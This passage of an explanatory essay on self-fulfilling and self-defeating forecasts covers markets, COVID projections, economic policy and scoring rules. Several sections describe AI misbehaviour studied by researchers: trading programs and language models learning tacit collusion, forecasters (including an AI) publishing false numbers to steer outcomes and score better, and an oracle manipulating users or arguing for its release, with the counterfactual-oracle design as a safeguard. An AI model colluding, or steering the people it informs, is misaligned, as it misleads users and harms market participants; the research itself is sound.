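Later studies disagree about how much of the decline publication explains. In *Anomalies across the globe*, Jacobs and Müller (2018) examined 241 signals in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) describes a study by Jensen and colleagues of 153 signals in 93 countries, in which most signals held up in new data, though the strongest weakened after publication. Investors everywhere can read the same journals, so the difference between countries suggests that publication weakens signals only where trading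 is easy.

The newest test, *What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026), covers about 200 signals. It compares the signals' median monthly return when all shares are included with the median for only the roughly 3,000 largest companies.

| Period | All shares | Largest companies only |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 48 | 26 |
| After 2005 | 19 | 7 |

Even small trading costs would wipe out the 7 basis points. After 2005, the signals' results varied only slightly more than they would by chance. The best surviving signal had earned 66 basis points a month, but only 6 after an adjustment for luck. Chen and Welch conclude that the signals were real but that traders have used them up.

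Chen and Welch compare calendar periods, so their figures combine the effect of publication with that of cheaper, faster trading. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) cautions that falling returns alone don't prove that too many investors are using a strategy, because luck and changes in risk or trading costs can also lower returns. Signals that researchers found by mechanically searching data have faded about as much as published ones. The evidence suggests that publication speeds up the loss of a signal's value, but it can't show precisely by how much.

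For the signals that McLean and Pontiff studied, a reader could still have made forecasts that were about right on average by reducing each published return by 58 percent. The reaction made the original forecasts wrong, but it was regular enough for a forecaster to allow for it.

### An options formula that came true and then failed

An option is the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price before a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the price of an option. Robert C. Merton, the son of the sociologist who wrote about the Last National Bank, helped develop it. A trader can copy an option's payoff by continually adjusting a holding of shares and cash, so the option should cost as much as copying it does. The only number in the formula that nobody can look up is how much the share price will fluctuate.

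The sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes the history of the Black–Scholes option-pricing formula in a 2003 paper with Yuval Millo and in his book *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). Option prices fitted the formula badly when an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973. Fischer Black sold sheets of calculated prices, which traders carried on the exchange floor. They sold options priced above the sheet's values and bought those priced below, and over the following years market prices moved towards the formula's values.

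One can check how well the Black–Scholes formula fits market prices by calculating the volatility that each option's price implies. The formula assumes that this volatility is the same for all options on the same shares, whatever their strike price, and by the mid-1980s it nearly was. On 19 October 1987, American share prices fell by more than 20 percent in a day, which was practically impossible under the formula's assumptions. Since then, options that pay out in a crash have cost more than the formula implies.

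The Black-Scholes option-pricing formula may have contributed to the stock market crash of October 1987. Many pension funds had bought portfolio insurance, a strategy that used the formula's logic to imitate an option by selling as the market fell. The formula assumes that such trades don't move the price. This was nearly true when a few funds used the strategy, but when many sold at once, they pushed prices down and had to sell more. Economists still argue about how much this mattered, partly because share prices also fell sharply in countries where portfolio insurance was rare.

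MacKenzie calls the way markets came to resemble the formula "performativity", and the reverse "counterperformativity". The formula's poorer fit after October 1987 is the stronger evidence that people's beliefs matter, since the mathematics of options did not change then. Traders could have reached prices similar to those of the earlier period without the sheets, because the formula describes a market where trading is cheap and easy, and trading became cheaper and easier in those years, as MacKenzie acknowledges.

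### AI traders

Traders increasingly use AI to forecast prices and place orders. One concern is that AI traders will learn to compete less with each other, which would make prices less accurate. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated well-informed traders who learned by trial and error. The traders earned more than they would have in competition, without any agreement or communication.

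Dou and colleagues found two ways that traders learned to hold back. When there was little random trading, they held back until the price showed that someone had traded aggressively, then traded aggressively themselves. When there was more random trading, a trader who happened to lose money on a large order often stopped placing large orders for good, even though such orders would usually have been profitable. Traders who all learn this way hold back because of the same mistake, without punishing one another.

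Aaron Brown objected in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025) that collusion requires a secret agreement and intent. This is a fair point about the word, but customers pay the same price with or without an agreement. The cause still matters to a regulator trying to stop the practice, who would have to treat a threat differently from a learning error.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, devised a test of whether traders who appear to collude are enforcing a cartel. They copy a running market, force one trader in the copy to cheat on the supposed cartel, and see whether its rival retaliates. In their market, two traders know that a share is worth more than its price. If they compete, the price moves on average two-thirds of the way to the true value. If they act as a cartel, each trades about a quarter less, the price moves only halfway, and they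 earn an eighth more.

The trading programs that learned by trial and error ended 86 percent of the way from the competitive outcome to the cartel outcome, yet no rival reacted to cheating, and cheating was profitable. When there was little random trading, rivals did react, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. The same learning method did produce real punishment when the programs set shop prices instead of trading shares. A program whose rival cut its price responded with a cut 1.3 times as large.

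None of the language models trading shares responded to a cheating rival unless Tran and Yu had told it to. Models that did not reason first barely adjusted their orders to the size of the market, so the same pair of models could look competitive in a small market and collusive in a large one. In the price-setting game, only GPT-5.2 of the nine prompted models punished rivals, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

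Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a rival that kept undercutting it, and the model learned to copy the rival's last price. When they paired two copies of this model, both charged about twice their costs. In four of nine training runs, when one copy cut its price, the other matched it, making the first cut unprofitable. Copies trained against a rival that matched their prices charged just as much, but neither responded when the other undercut it.

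An observer who saw only the prices could not have told these two pairs apart, but a forecaster would need to in order to predict the effect of a price cut. Tran and Yu could tell them apart because they could copy the market and experiment on the copy. No one can copy the New York Stock Exchange, although a regulator could test a firm's trading software in a simulated market. Tran and Yu tested mostly small models in simple markets, so their results don't rule out collusion among more capable models.

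Another concern is crowding, in which similar models make the same trades because they share errors. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that markets can turn many poor individual judgements into good prices only if the errors are independent, and that traders who use the same model or similar training data may share errors. Muth's theory depends on the same condition. If 100 traders each misjudge a share's value by about $10 in unrelated ways, their average is typically off by about $1. If half the variance in their errors comes from a common source, the average is typically off by about $7.

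This argument is largely untested, because few studies have measured how much AI traders' errors overlap in real markets. Crowding has hurt computerised funds before. In August 2007, several funds with similar strategies lost heavily within a few days, probably because one of them had to sell its holdings quickly, which lowered the value of what the others held.

Shared forecasts would also lose value as more people used them. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) reports that trading on an AI agent's forecasts earned significant excess returns at daily frequency. Earlier computer trading had nearly eliminated such returns. If many funds ran the same agent, they would bid up the same shares within minutes, and its forecasts would weaken as the published signals did.

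### Forecasts of job losses from AI

Robert Shiller, who won a Nobel prize for his work on asset prices, has argued that public stories about the economy can cause booms and recessions. He applied this to AI in a June 2026 essay in *The New York Times*, summarised in *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling prophesy* (Roytburg, 2026). Shiller accepts that AI could reduce employment but worries more about the fear that it will. If millions of people expect to lose their income and spend less, he wrote, "there is a risk that fear can actually help birth the reality".

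He thinks the 1929 crash alone could not have caused the Great Depression, because only about 2 percent of American households owned shares that year. In his view, the Depression worsened because people became unsure of their future income and stopped spending. He also notes that journalists blamed the 1957–58 downturn on factory machines and called it the "Automation Recession," but observers later regarded it as an ordinary recession.

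Fear of job losses from AI could raise unemployment without making the forecasts come true. Suppose AI alone would eliminate 3 percent of jobs, and each percentage point of expected job losses eliminates another 0.2 percent of jobs because people spend less. If people expect 50 percent of jobs to disappear, 13 percent do, more than four times as many as without the fear but far fewer than predicted. Only a forecast of 3.75 percent would come true if people believed it. In a classification by Richard Henshel, which Patomäki reproduces, a self-fulfilling reaction makes a forecast of direction, such as "fewer jobs", more accurate, but has an uncertain effect on the accuracy of a precise number.

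The fear is widespread. According to Roytburg, 70 percent of Americans told the pollster Quinnipiac in March 2026 that they expected AI to leave fewer jobs, up from 56 percent a year earlier. Shiller blames AI executives in particular for this fear. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, though he has since moved his timeline back.

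The data so far show little sign of the predicted job losses. The Yale Budget Lab has found no significant change in the mix of occupations among the jobs most exposed to AI since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. In August 2026, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson said there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", although he expects AI to affect entry-level jobs (Slashdot, *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*, 2026).

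These findings are evidence that AI has not replaced workers on a large scale so far, but they hardly test Shiller's warning. Frightened households cut back on restaurant meals and new cars, so waiters and factory workers would lose jobs as well as programmers. Consumer confidence has reached record lows and hiring has slowed, as he would expect, but both could have other causes.

A better test would compare people who heard the forecasts with similar people who did not. Shiller cites a study of this kind, which found that after President Roosevelt's reassuring radio address in 1935, spending rose in cities where more people could have heard it.

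## Forecasts that guide government policy

Governments pay for forecasts so that they can act on them. When officials act on a forecast of disaster, they may prevent the disaster and so make the forecast false, even if the public never hears of the forecast.

### The COVID-19 projections of March 2020

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, which projected how many people COVID-19 would kill. They simulated the spread of the virus through households, schools, workplaces and the wider community. For their main projections for Great Britain, they assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others.

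| Policy | Projected deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| No measures, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 |
| Isolating the sick, quarantining their households and distancing the over-70s | About 250,000 |
| Distancing everyone and isolating the sick, plus household quarantine, school closures or both | 8,700 to 98,000 over two years |

The team called the first scenario unlikely, because people would probably become more careful without being told to. Under the second, patients would need at least eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide, so the team recommended the third. As BusinessLIVE reported in *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls* (2020), Prime Minister Boris Johnson closed down social life the same day. A national lockdown followed a week later.

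In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (2021), van Basshuysen, White and colleagues describe how Imperial College London's Covid-19 model may have changed the epidemic in the UK. Until early March 2020, the government's scientific advisers had offered ministers a range of options. The Imperial team's report included a graph showing demand for intensive-care beds far above supply. Two days after first discussing the report, the advisers called for schools to close. Ministers adopted almost all the measures the team recommended. The projections may also have persuaded members of the public to see fewer people, though this is harder to show.

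Far fewer people died than the 510,000 the model projected, and critics called it too pessimistic. Van Basshuysen and colleagues reply that the number was a projection only of what would happen if nobody did anything. They compare the model to a doctor who warns a patient that continuing to smoke and drink will probably lead to a fatal heart attack within ten years. The doctor's warning wasn't wrong if the patient gives up both and survives.

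The defence is sound, but it means that nobody can check the 510,000 figure, because the condition it assumed never held. We can check the projections for policies like the ones the government adopted, and these were too low. More than 150,000 people in Britain died with COVID-19 over the next two years. The comparison is rough, since no scenario matched the government's decisions exactly and more contagious variants appeared later.

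A similar confusion arose on 25 March 2020, when Neil Ferguson, who led the team, told a parliamentary committee that British deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000. Some commentators treated this as a retraction of the first projection, but the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction (2020) pointed out that the new figure was based on restrictions continuing. The new forecast was for the policy actually in force, and it proved wrong within a month, when British hospital deaths passed 20,000.

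Misreading a projection as a failed forecast can affect later policy. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that doubts about the Imperial model may have made ministers less willing to order the short lockdown their advisers asked for in autumn 2020. They think it is fair to credit a model for its good effects afterwards, but not to design a model to produce them. If modellers exaggerated a danger to make people careful, people would have good reason to ignore the next warning.

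### One forecast for each action

The usual remedy is a conditional forecast, which predicts the outcome of each possible action. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, projects a separate range of temperatures for each scenario of future emissions.

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij use a simplified epidemic to show why conditional forecasts help. Officials order social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above one half. Distancing always leads to few infections, and doing nothing always leads to many.

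| Published forecast | What officials do | Infections |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of many infections above 50 percent | Order distancing | Few |
| Chance of many infections 50 percent or less | Nothing | Many |
| Many without distancing, few with it | Order distancing | Few |

No single probability is correct, because the outcome drops abruptly when the forecast passes one half, as it did with Ana's cycling. The pair of forecasts in the last row is correct, because officials use it to choose distancing and the forecast for distancing then comes true.

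Boeken and colleagues prove when a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist. If we know only which variables can influence which, the guarantee holds if and only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action it is conditioned on. This means that once we know the action, knowing the forecast gives no further information about the outcome. A correct conditional forecast may still exist when this condition fails.

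The condition can fail when a policymaker knows something the forecaster doesn't. Suppose a minister orders a lockdown despite a reassuring forecast. She probably has alarming information, so we should expect more deaths than if she had ordered the same lockdown after a frightening forecast. The forecast then helps predict the outcome even when we know the action.

The condition also fails if the public reads the forecast and reacts to it directly. Suppose 250,000 people would die without a lockdown if nobody had seen a forecast, and every 10 deaths in a published forecast make people careful enough to prevent 4. If the modellers publish 250,000, then 150,000 die. If they publish about 179,000, the forecast comes true, which makes it a fixed point. With a lockdown, the public's reaction might be weaker and the fixed point might be 36,000. The modellers can publish a fixed point for each policy,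 so that the forecasts stay accurate whichever policy officials choose, provided that the modellers know how strongly the public will react.

It is difficult to know how people will react to a forecast. The Imperial model had no term for people's reactions to its projections, and van Basshuysen and colleagues note that such reactions change as people grow tired of restrictions or lose trust in experts. Modellers could instead condition on behaviour as well as policy, for example by publishing a forecast for each level of contact between households. Such forecasts are more likely to be right, but they leave officials to guess which level of contact a lockdown would produce.

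### When officials watch prices

A market price is a single forecast, and traders can't quote a different one for each action a regulator might take. Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward S. Prescott studied the problem this creates in 2010.

Suppose a bank's shares could be worth anything from $0 to $100 each if the regulator does nothing. A rescue adds $20, and the regulator wants to rescue only banks whose shares would be worth less than $50 without help. Traders know each bank's true condition, but the regulator sees only the price. If traders expect a rescue, shares worth $40 without help trade at $60. Shares in a healthy bank that are worth $60 without help also trade at $60.

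The regulator can't tell these banks apart. If she rescues every bank whose shares trade at $60, she wastes money on the healthy one, and its price rises to $80. If she never rescues a bank at that price, the weak bank's shares fall to $40, which reveals its trouble and makes her want to rescue it. So she can't learn from prices everything the traders know and also act on it as she would like. Only prices between $50 and $70 are ambiguous, since a bank in deeper trouble trades below $50 even with a rescue.

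Bond and colleagues found that the regulator can learn from prices if she also has good information of her own. In the example, a price of $60 narrows the bank's unaided value to $40 or $60, and she could tell which from even a rough inspection. She could also watch the price of a separate bet that pays out only if she rescues the bank. Traders would pay a lot for it if they knew the bank was weak, and little if they knew it was sound.

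Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford described a similar problem for central banks in 1997. If a central bank used private forecasts of inflation to hold inflation exactly at its target, every good forecast would equal the target, and the bank could no longer use the forecasts to decide what to do.

A central bank that aims only to bring inflation close to its target can still get some signal from forecasts, but it has to react strongly to that signal. Suppose inflation would be 4 percent at the current interest rate, and the target is 2 percent. For each percentage point the forecast is above 2, the bank raises interest rates enough to cut inflation by nine points. The forecast that comes true is then 2.2 percent, which is close to the target. But a forecast error of 0.1 points moves inflation by 0.9 points. The more closely the bank stabilises inflation, the more it depends on small differences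 between forecasts.

Bernanke and Woodford concluded that a central bank should keep its own model of the economy and treat private forecasts as one input. The bank could also ask forecasters what inflation they would expect at each interest rate, though it is hard to pay them in a way that encourages honest answers.

### When people respond to the rule

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that people's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the relationships that forecasters estimated under the old one. With this argument, now called the Lucas critique, he challenged an assumption officials often make, that an action will have the same effect as it had in the past.

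Lucas's most famous example is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. Many economists in the 1960s and 1970s thought that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own product before they know what is happening to prices in general. When their price rises unexpectedly, they think it may have risen relative to others, so they produce more.

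Suppose inflation has varied randomly around an average of 2 percent a year, and each point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent. In years when inflation was 4 percent, output was 1 percent higher than normal. A forecaster with good data would find that higher inflation reliably goes with higher output. But if the government raises inflation to 4 percent every year, sellers come to expect 4 percent, and the extra output disappears.

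The size of the effect also depends on policy. Sellers respond to a surprising price in proportion to the share of the variance in price surprises that comes from changes in relative prices. If relative and general prices are equally variable, that share is one half. If policy triples the variance of general prices, the share falls to a quarter, and a surprise of the same size raises output half as much.

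Lucas's second example is a tax credit for firms that buy new equipment. If the credit is temporary, firms hurry to invest before it ends. He calculated that a credit that is usually off for five years and then on for one could have about 4.5 times the effect predicted by an earlier study, which had treated the credit as permanent. He thought a more realistic model would reduce this ratio somewhat. Still, a forecast of a tax credit's effect is incomplete unless it specifies how long firms expect the credit to last.

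Here the condition that Boeken and colleagues identified fails. The action doesn't account for the whole effect, because people also react to the rule they think it follows. Lucas proposed forecasting the effects of rules instead of single decisions, and announcing the rules. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence." Outsiders can't predict what people will do if those people can only guess at the rule.

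Lucas accepted that existing models forecast well over short periods because forecasters kept adjusting them to recent data. Economists still disagree about how much his critique matters in practice. It should matter most when a government does something people have never seen it do, and least when a policy changes slightly within a familiar range.

### Promises that a government would rather break

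Announcing a rule helps only if people believe that the government will follow it. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward C. Prescott showed that people may have good reason to doubt this. They give the example of a government that doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain. If people were sure that it would never build levees there, they wouldn't build houses. But once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the levees.

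Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent because the plan that is best today is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. A government's promise about future policy is a forecast of its own behavior. In the flood plain, the forecast "we will not build levees" is self-defeating even if it is sincere.

The same reasoning applies to inflation. Suppose unemployment is 5 percent when inflation is what people expect, and each point of unexpected inflation cuts it by half a point. Suppose too that once expectations are set, officials always find that 4 percent inflation gives the best balance between inflation and unemployment. If they promise zero inflation and everyone believes them, they can create 4 percent and reduce unemployment to 3 percent. But people who understand this expect 4 percent from the start, so inflation is 4 percent and unemployment stays at 5 percent. A government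 that could bind itself to zero inflation would have the same unemployment without the inflation.

The only forecast that comes true here is 4 percent, and it comes true however well officials understand the economy. A better forecasting model wouldn't help them. They need a way to make breaking the promise costly or impossible, such as a law against building on the flood plain or an independent central bank. (An AI order might be able to bind itself more firmly than an elected government can.)

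Kydland and Prescott also considered officials who don't understand the economy. The officials estimate a model, choose the policy that looks best, watch people adapt, and estimate again. This is the same procedure as retraining a machine-learning model. In most of their examples, the procedure settled on a policy that looked best given how people were behaving but was worse than one the government could have committed to. In others, it never settled, and the attempts to stabilise the economy made the economy less stable.

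### People who change what the model scores

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when officials use it for control. Economists call this Goodhart's law. For example, on and off between 1973 and 1980, the Bank penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, because growth in deposits went along with growth in lending. Banks then arranged for firms to borrow directly from investors in ways that didn't add to deposits, so growth in the official figures slowed more than growth in borrowing.

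Computer scientists study a version of this in which a model scores individuals and each person tries to improve their score. *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, describes it as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, aiming to accept those who really qualify and reject the rest. The Contestant, who stands for everyone the rule applies to, then changes their recorded features if the benefit exceeds the cost.

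*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example with a pass mark. Suppose that people qualify if their true score is at least 50, and that anyone can raise their recorded score by up to two points and will do so if it lets them pass. If the decision maker publishes a pass mark of 50, people with true scores of 48 and 49 raise their recorded scores and pass. If the published mark is 52, people with 50 and 51 raise their recorded scores to 52, while those with 48 and 49 can't reach it, so the people who pass are exactly those who qualify.

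The Jury has corrected for the reaction, much as the economist did by publishing a wheat price of $6.25. But people with 50 and 51 must go to the trouble of raising their scores to prove something that was already true. The higher mark also works only if the Jury knows how far people can raise their scores. If some can add five points and others none, no pass mark sorts everyone correctly. A tax authority faces the same problem. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) notes that tax evaders may write their returns to avoid an audit, and the authority knows neither their true incomes nor how hard it is for them to hide money.

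Keeping the rule secret doesn't necessarily help. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) considers people who have to infer the rule from what happened to others. In the pass-mark example, suppose the mark is secretly 52 but people think it is 50. Those with 50 and 51 see no need to act, and the Jury rejects them although they qualify. Those with 48 and 49 go to the trouble of reaching 50 and fail anyway. The Jury's decisions would have been more accurate if it had published the mark.

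Finding the best rule can also take too much computation. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the general problem is intractable, meaning that no known method solves the hardest large cases in a reasonable time. But Hardt and colleagues showed that for a natural class of costs, the Jury can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy by learning from examples, even if it doesn't know at first who qualifies.

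Sometimes people respond by really changing, as when an applicant learns the material for a test instead of buying the answers. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), Penn and Patty study people who decide whether to comply with a rule, knowing that an algorithm will judge them and may trigger a penalty. The share who comply then depends on the algorithm's accuracy and the size of the penalty. An agency that raises fines may find that its old estimate of how many people cheat is now too high because more people comply, as the agency wanted.

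### A warning that changed little

Reactions to official forecasts can also be weak. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil, their school and their community to estimate the pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. School staff could see whether the system classed a pupil as low, moderate or high risk.

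In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues studied the records of over 200,000 pupils. About 97 percent of those the state's prediction system classed as low risk graduated on time, compared with 70 percent of those it classed as high risk. The system ranked pupils well, but the state wanted it to help them graduate.

To test whether it did, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the cutoff for a higher-risk category. These pupils were nearly identical except for their label, so any difference in graduation should come from how schools or pupils responded to the label. The higher-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 12, so it may have helped somewhat or not at all. The estimate applies to pupils near the cutoffs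 and may not hold for those at greatest risk.

The cutoffs made this comparison possible because they gave similar pupils different labels. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove that past data often can't reveal a forecast's effect, even when every forecast was recorded. If a model always gives the same score to the same kind of pupil, nobody sees how those pupils would have done with a different score. Adding some randomness to the forecasts also helps, and so can using a model complex enough that its scores vary in ways that pupils' outcomes would not if there were no forecasts.

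The weak reactions are not surprising. Using the system was voluntary, although about two-thirds of districts logged on regularly. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no firm instructions for acting on the scores and didn't systematically record what help pupils received. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues add that dropout is concentrated in a few places, with five schools accounting for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. They calculated that the state could have chosen pupils to help just as effectively by looking only at their schools and districts. Identifying at-risk pupils also doesn't make up for a school's shortage of counsellors.

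A high-risk label could also hurt a pupil if teachers expected less of them. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes a former Milwaukee pupil, Kennise Perry, who said of children with the label that "you're not even giving them a chance". The comparison at the cutoffs showed no evidence of harm on average, but an average would not show whether some pupils received extra help while others lost encouragement.

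The state's forecasts stayed accurate partly because they had little effect, whereas the hospital's forecasts led to phone calls that kept high-risk patients from coming back.

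## Forecasters who gain by steering the outcome

A forecaster rewarded for accuracy can gain by making the outcome easier to predict. Suppose a newspaper hires someone to publish the chance that a bank will suffer a run, and cuts her pay in proportion to her squared error. Depositors react to the forecast, so the chance of a run is 15 percent plus half of whatever she publishes. The only fixed point is 30 percent, and if she publishes it, her squared error averages 0.21. If she publishes zero, the chance of a run falls to 15 percent and her squared error averages 0.15, so she earns more by publishing a number she knows to be false.

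Average squared error is the sum of two parts. The first is the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance, which is 0 for the honest forecast and 0.0225 for the forecast of zero. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when the chance is 50 percent. It is 0.21 under the honest forecast, when the chance of a run is 30 percent, and about 0.13 under the forecast of zero, when the chance is 15 percent. The lie adds 0.0225 to the first part but takes about 0.08 off the second, so it lowers her average error.

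A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when we judge each possible forecast by the outcome it brings about. Here that forecast is zero, while the stable forecast is 30 percent. Depositors happen to benefit from the lie, but at a weaker bank they would not. If the chance of a run there is 35 percent plus half the published number, the honest forecast is 70 percent and the best-paid one is 100 percent, which raises the chance of a run to 85 percent. The forecaster can expect a higher payment when the outcome is more certain, whether that outcome is a run or no run. Perdomo's example, in which steering cut the error from 0.25 to 0.01, is an extreme case of this effect.

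### Why a better scoring rule doesn't solve the problem

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't affect the outcome does best, on average, only by reporting the probabilities she believes. Squared error and many other rules are strictly proper. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) proves that none of them guarantees honesty when forecasts affect outcomes. For any such rule and any probability between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function whose only fixed point is that probability but under which another forecast scores better on average. This holds even if the outcome's probability always changes by less than the forecast does.

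A forecaster can gain from a small lie because it adds almost nothing to her error, while its effect on the outcome can reduce that error by much more. If the newspaper's forecaster publishes 29 percent instead of 30, the inaccuracy adds 0.000025 to her average error. But runs become slightly rarer, which reduces the error by about 0.002, some 80 times as much. Honesty is best only in the rare case where a small change in the outcome would make it no easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point (a forecast that remains accurate once published), unless it assigns some outcome zero probability. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, half of the highest-scoring forecasts were more than 0.076 from the true probabilities in straight-line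 distance.

If there are only two outcomes and we know how strongly people can react, a carefully chosen rule can bring the best-paid forecast as close to the truth as we like, but it makes the stakes very uneven. Suppose the outcome moves by up to half a point for each point of the forecast, and we want forecasts within one percentage point of the truth. The rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use then penalizes a small error near two-thirds about 360 times as heavily as the same error near one-half. They prove that every rule that achieves such accuracy has this kind of imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no strictly proper rule can bring the best-paid forecast as close to the truth as we like, and the unavoidable error grows with the strength of the reaction.

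Honest forecasters may still care which fixed point they publish. In another of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be accurate if published. Under squared error, 10 and 90 percent score equally well and 60 percent scores worse. If the top fixed point were 95 percent instead of 90, the AI would get its best score by forecasting a 95 percent chance of a run, and every reader who checked would find the forecast accurate.

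### Misleading the person who decides

Making a forecast conditional on each action can keep it from affecting that action's outcome, but it can still affect which action someone takes. Boeken and colleagues adapt a 2010 example from Othman and Sandholm, in which a company will develop whichever of two drugs has the better forecast. The heart drug has a 50 percent chance of working and the skin drug 25 percent. If the forecaster reports these chances, the company picks the heart drug and the forecaster's squared error averages 0.25. If the forecaster says 20 percent for the heart drug, the company picks the skin drug and the error averages 0.19. The company never develops the heart drug, so nobody finds out that the forecaster lied about it.

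Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't always stop forecasters from gaining by steering the outcome. Their theorem applies even when the forecast has no effect on what each action leads to. For any rule that gives higher scores on easy questions than on hard ones, as the usual rules do, there is some way of choosing actions under which the highest-scoring forecast is wrong, even about the action taken. The proof uses a decision maker who tends to choose the hard-to-predict action when the forecast is right and the easy one when it is slightly wrong. Few real officials would behave like this. The theorem rules out a scoring rule that works with every decision maker, but one may still exist for a decision maker whose method we know.

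Such a rule exists for the drug company. It can pay the forecaster a share of what the chosen drug earns, so that both want the better drug. The share alone doesn't reward exact probabilities, since saying 60 percent for the heart drug would earn as much as saying 50. Boeken and colleagues therefore add an accuracy bonus that is too small to make it worth steering the company to a worse drug. The company must know roughly how far apart its options are in value and be able to put a number on every outcome. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, objects that putting a number on every outcome is often hard, and that some outcomes could change what the decision maker wants or can honestly report.

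The other remedy from Boeken and colleagues is to penalise only the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance, ignoring how unpredictable the event was. The newspaper's forecaster would then lose nothing for an honest 30 percent and 0.0225 for a false zero. The newspaper doesn't know the true chance, so it must estimate it from several cases. Suppose the forecaster publishes 30 percent for each of 100 similar banks. Even if that is the true chance, the share that suffer runs will typically differ from 30 percent by four or five points through luck, which adds about 0.0021 to the squared gap on average. The newspaper subtracts this amount so that an honest forecaster's penalty averages zero.

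This method needs at least two outcomes for every action someone takes, so it can't score a forecast of a single war or merger. It also removes the reward for steering without adding a penalty. The drug forecaster would gain nothing by lying about the heart drug, but would lose nothing either, because the company never tests it. A forecaster who could truthfully predict either a run or no run would earn the same either way.

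### Oracles that nobody reads

AI safety researchers use the word "oracle" for an AI system that only answers questions. Some have hoped that an oracle would be safer than a system that acts in the world, but its answers can still change what people do. An oracle that wanted accuracy above everything might therefore try to make people easier to predict. Hudson repeats an extreme version of this worry, that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one". Acting on that reasoning would require a very capable oracle and very trusting users. Steering users towards dull, predictable choices would require much less capability and trust.

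Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed the worst, an oracle of unlimited intelligence that knows some answer that would persuade its users to release it. Their main design, the counterfactual oracle, works as follows:

1. Someone asks for a number, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle answers.
2. Occasionally, at random, a device hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the real figure and rewards the oracle according to a strictly proper rule.
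3. The rest of the time, the operators end the session without any reward, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only for answers that nobody reads, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best answer is the profit the company would make if nobody saw the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this with a causal diagram in which nothing in the actual world influences the oracle's reward.

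The answer may therefore be wrong when people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, the oracle, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the oracle published a forecast of 6. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true for that company, but training did not reward the oracle for finding it. The oracle's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but never did for published ones.

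*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will defeat themselves. For example, an oracle could predict how many people an epidemic would kill if everyone ignored the forecast. Officials need that number, but once they act on it, it no longer describes the future, as with the Imperial team's estimate of 510,000 deaths.

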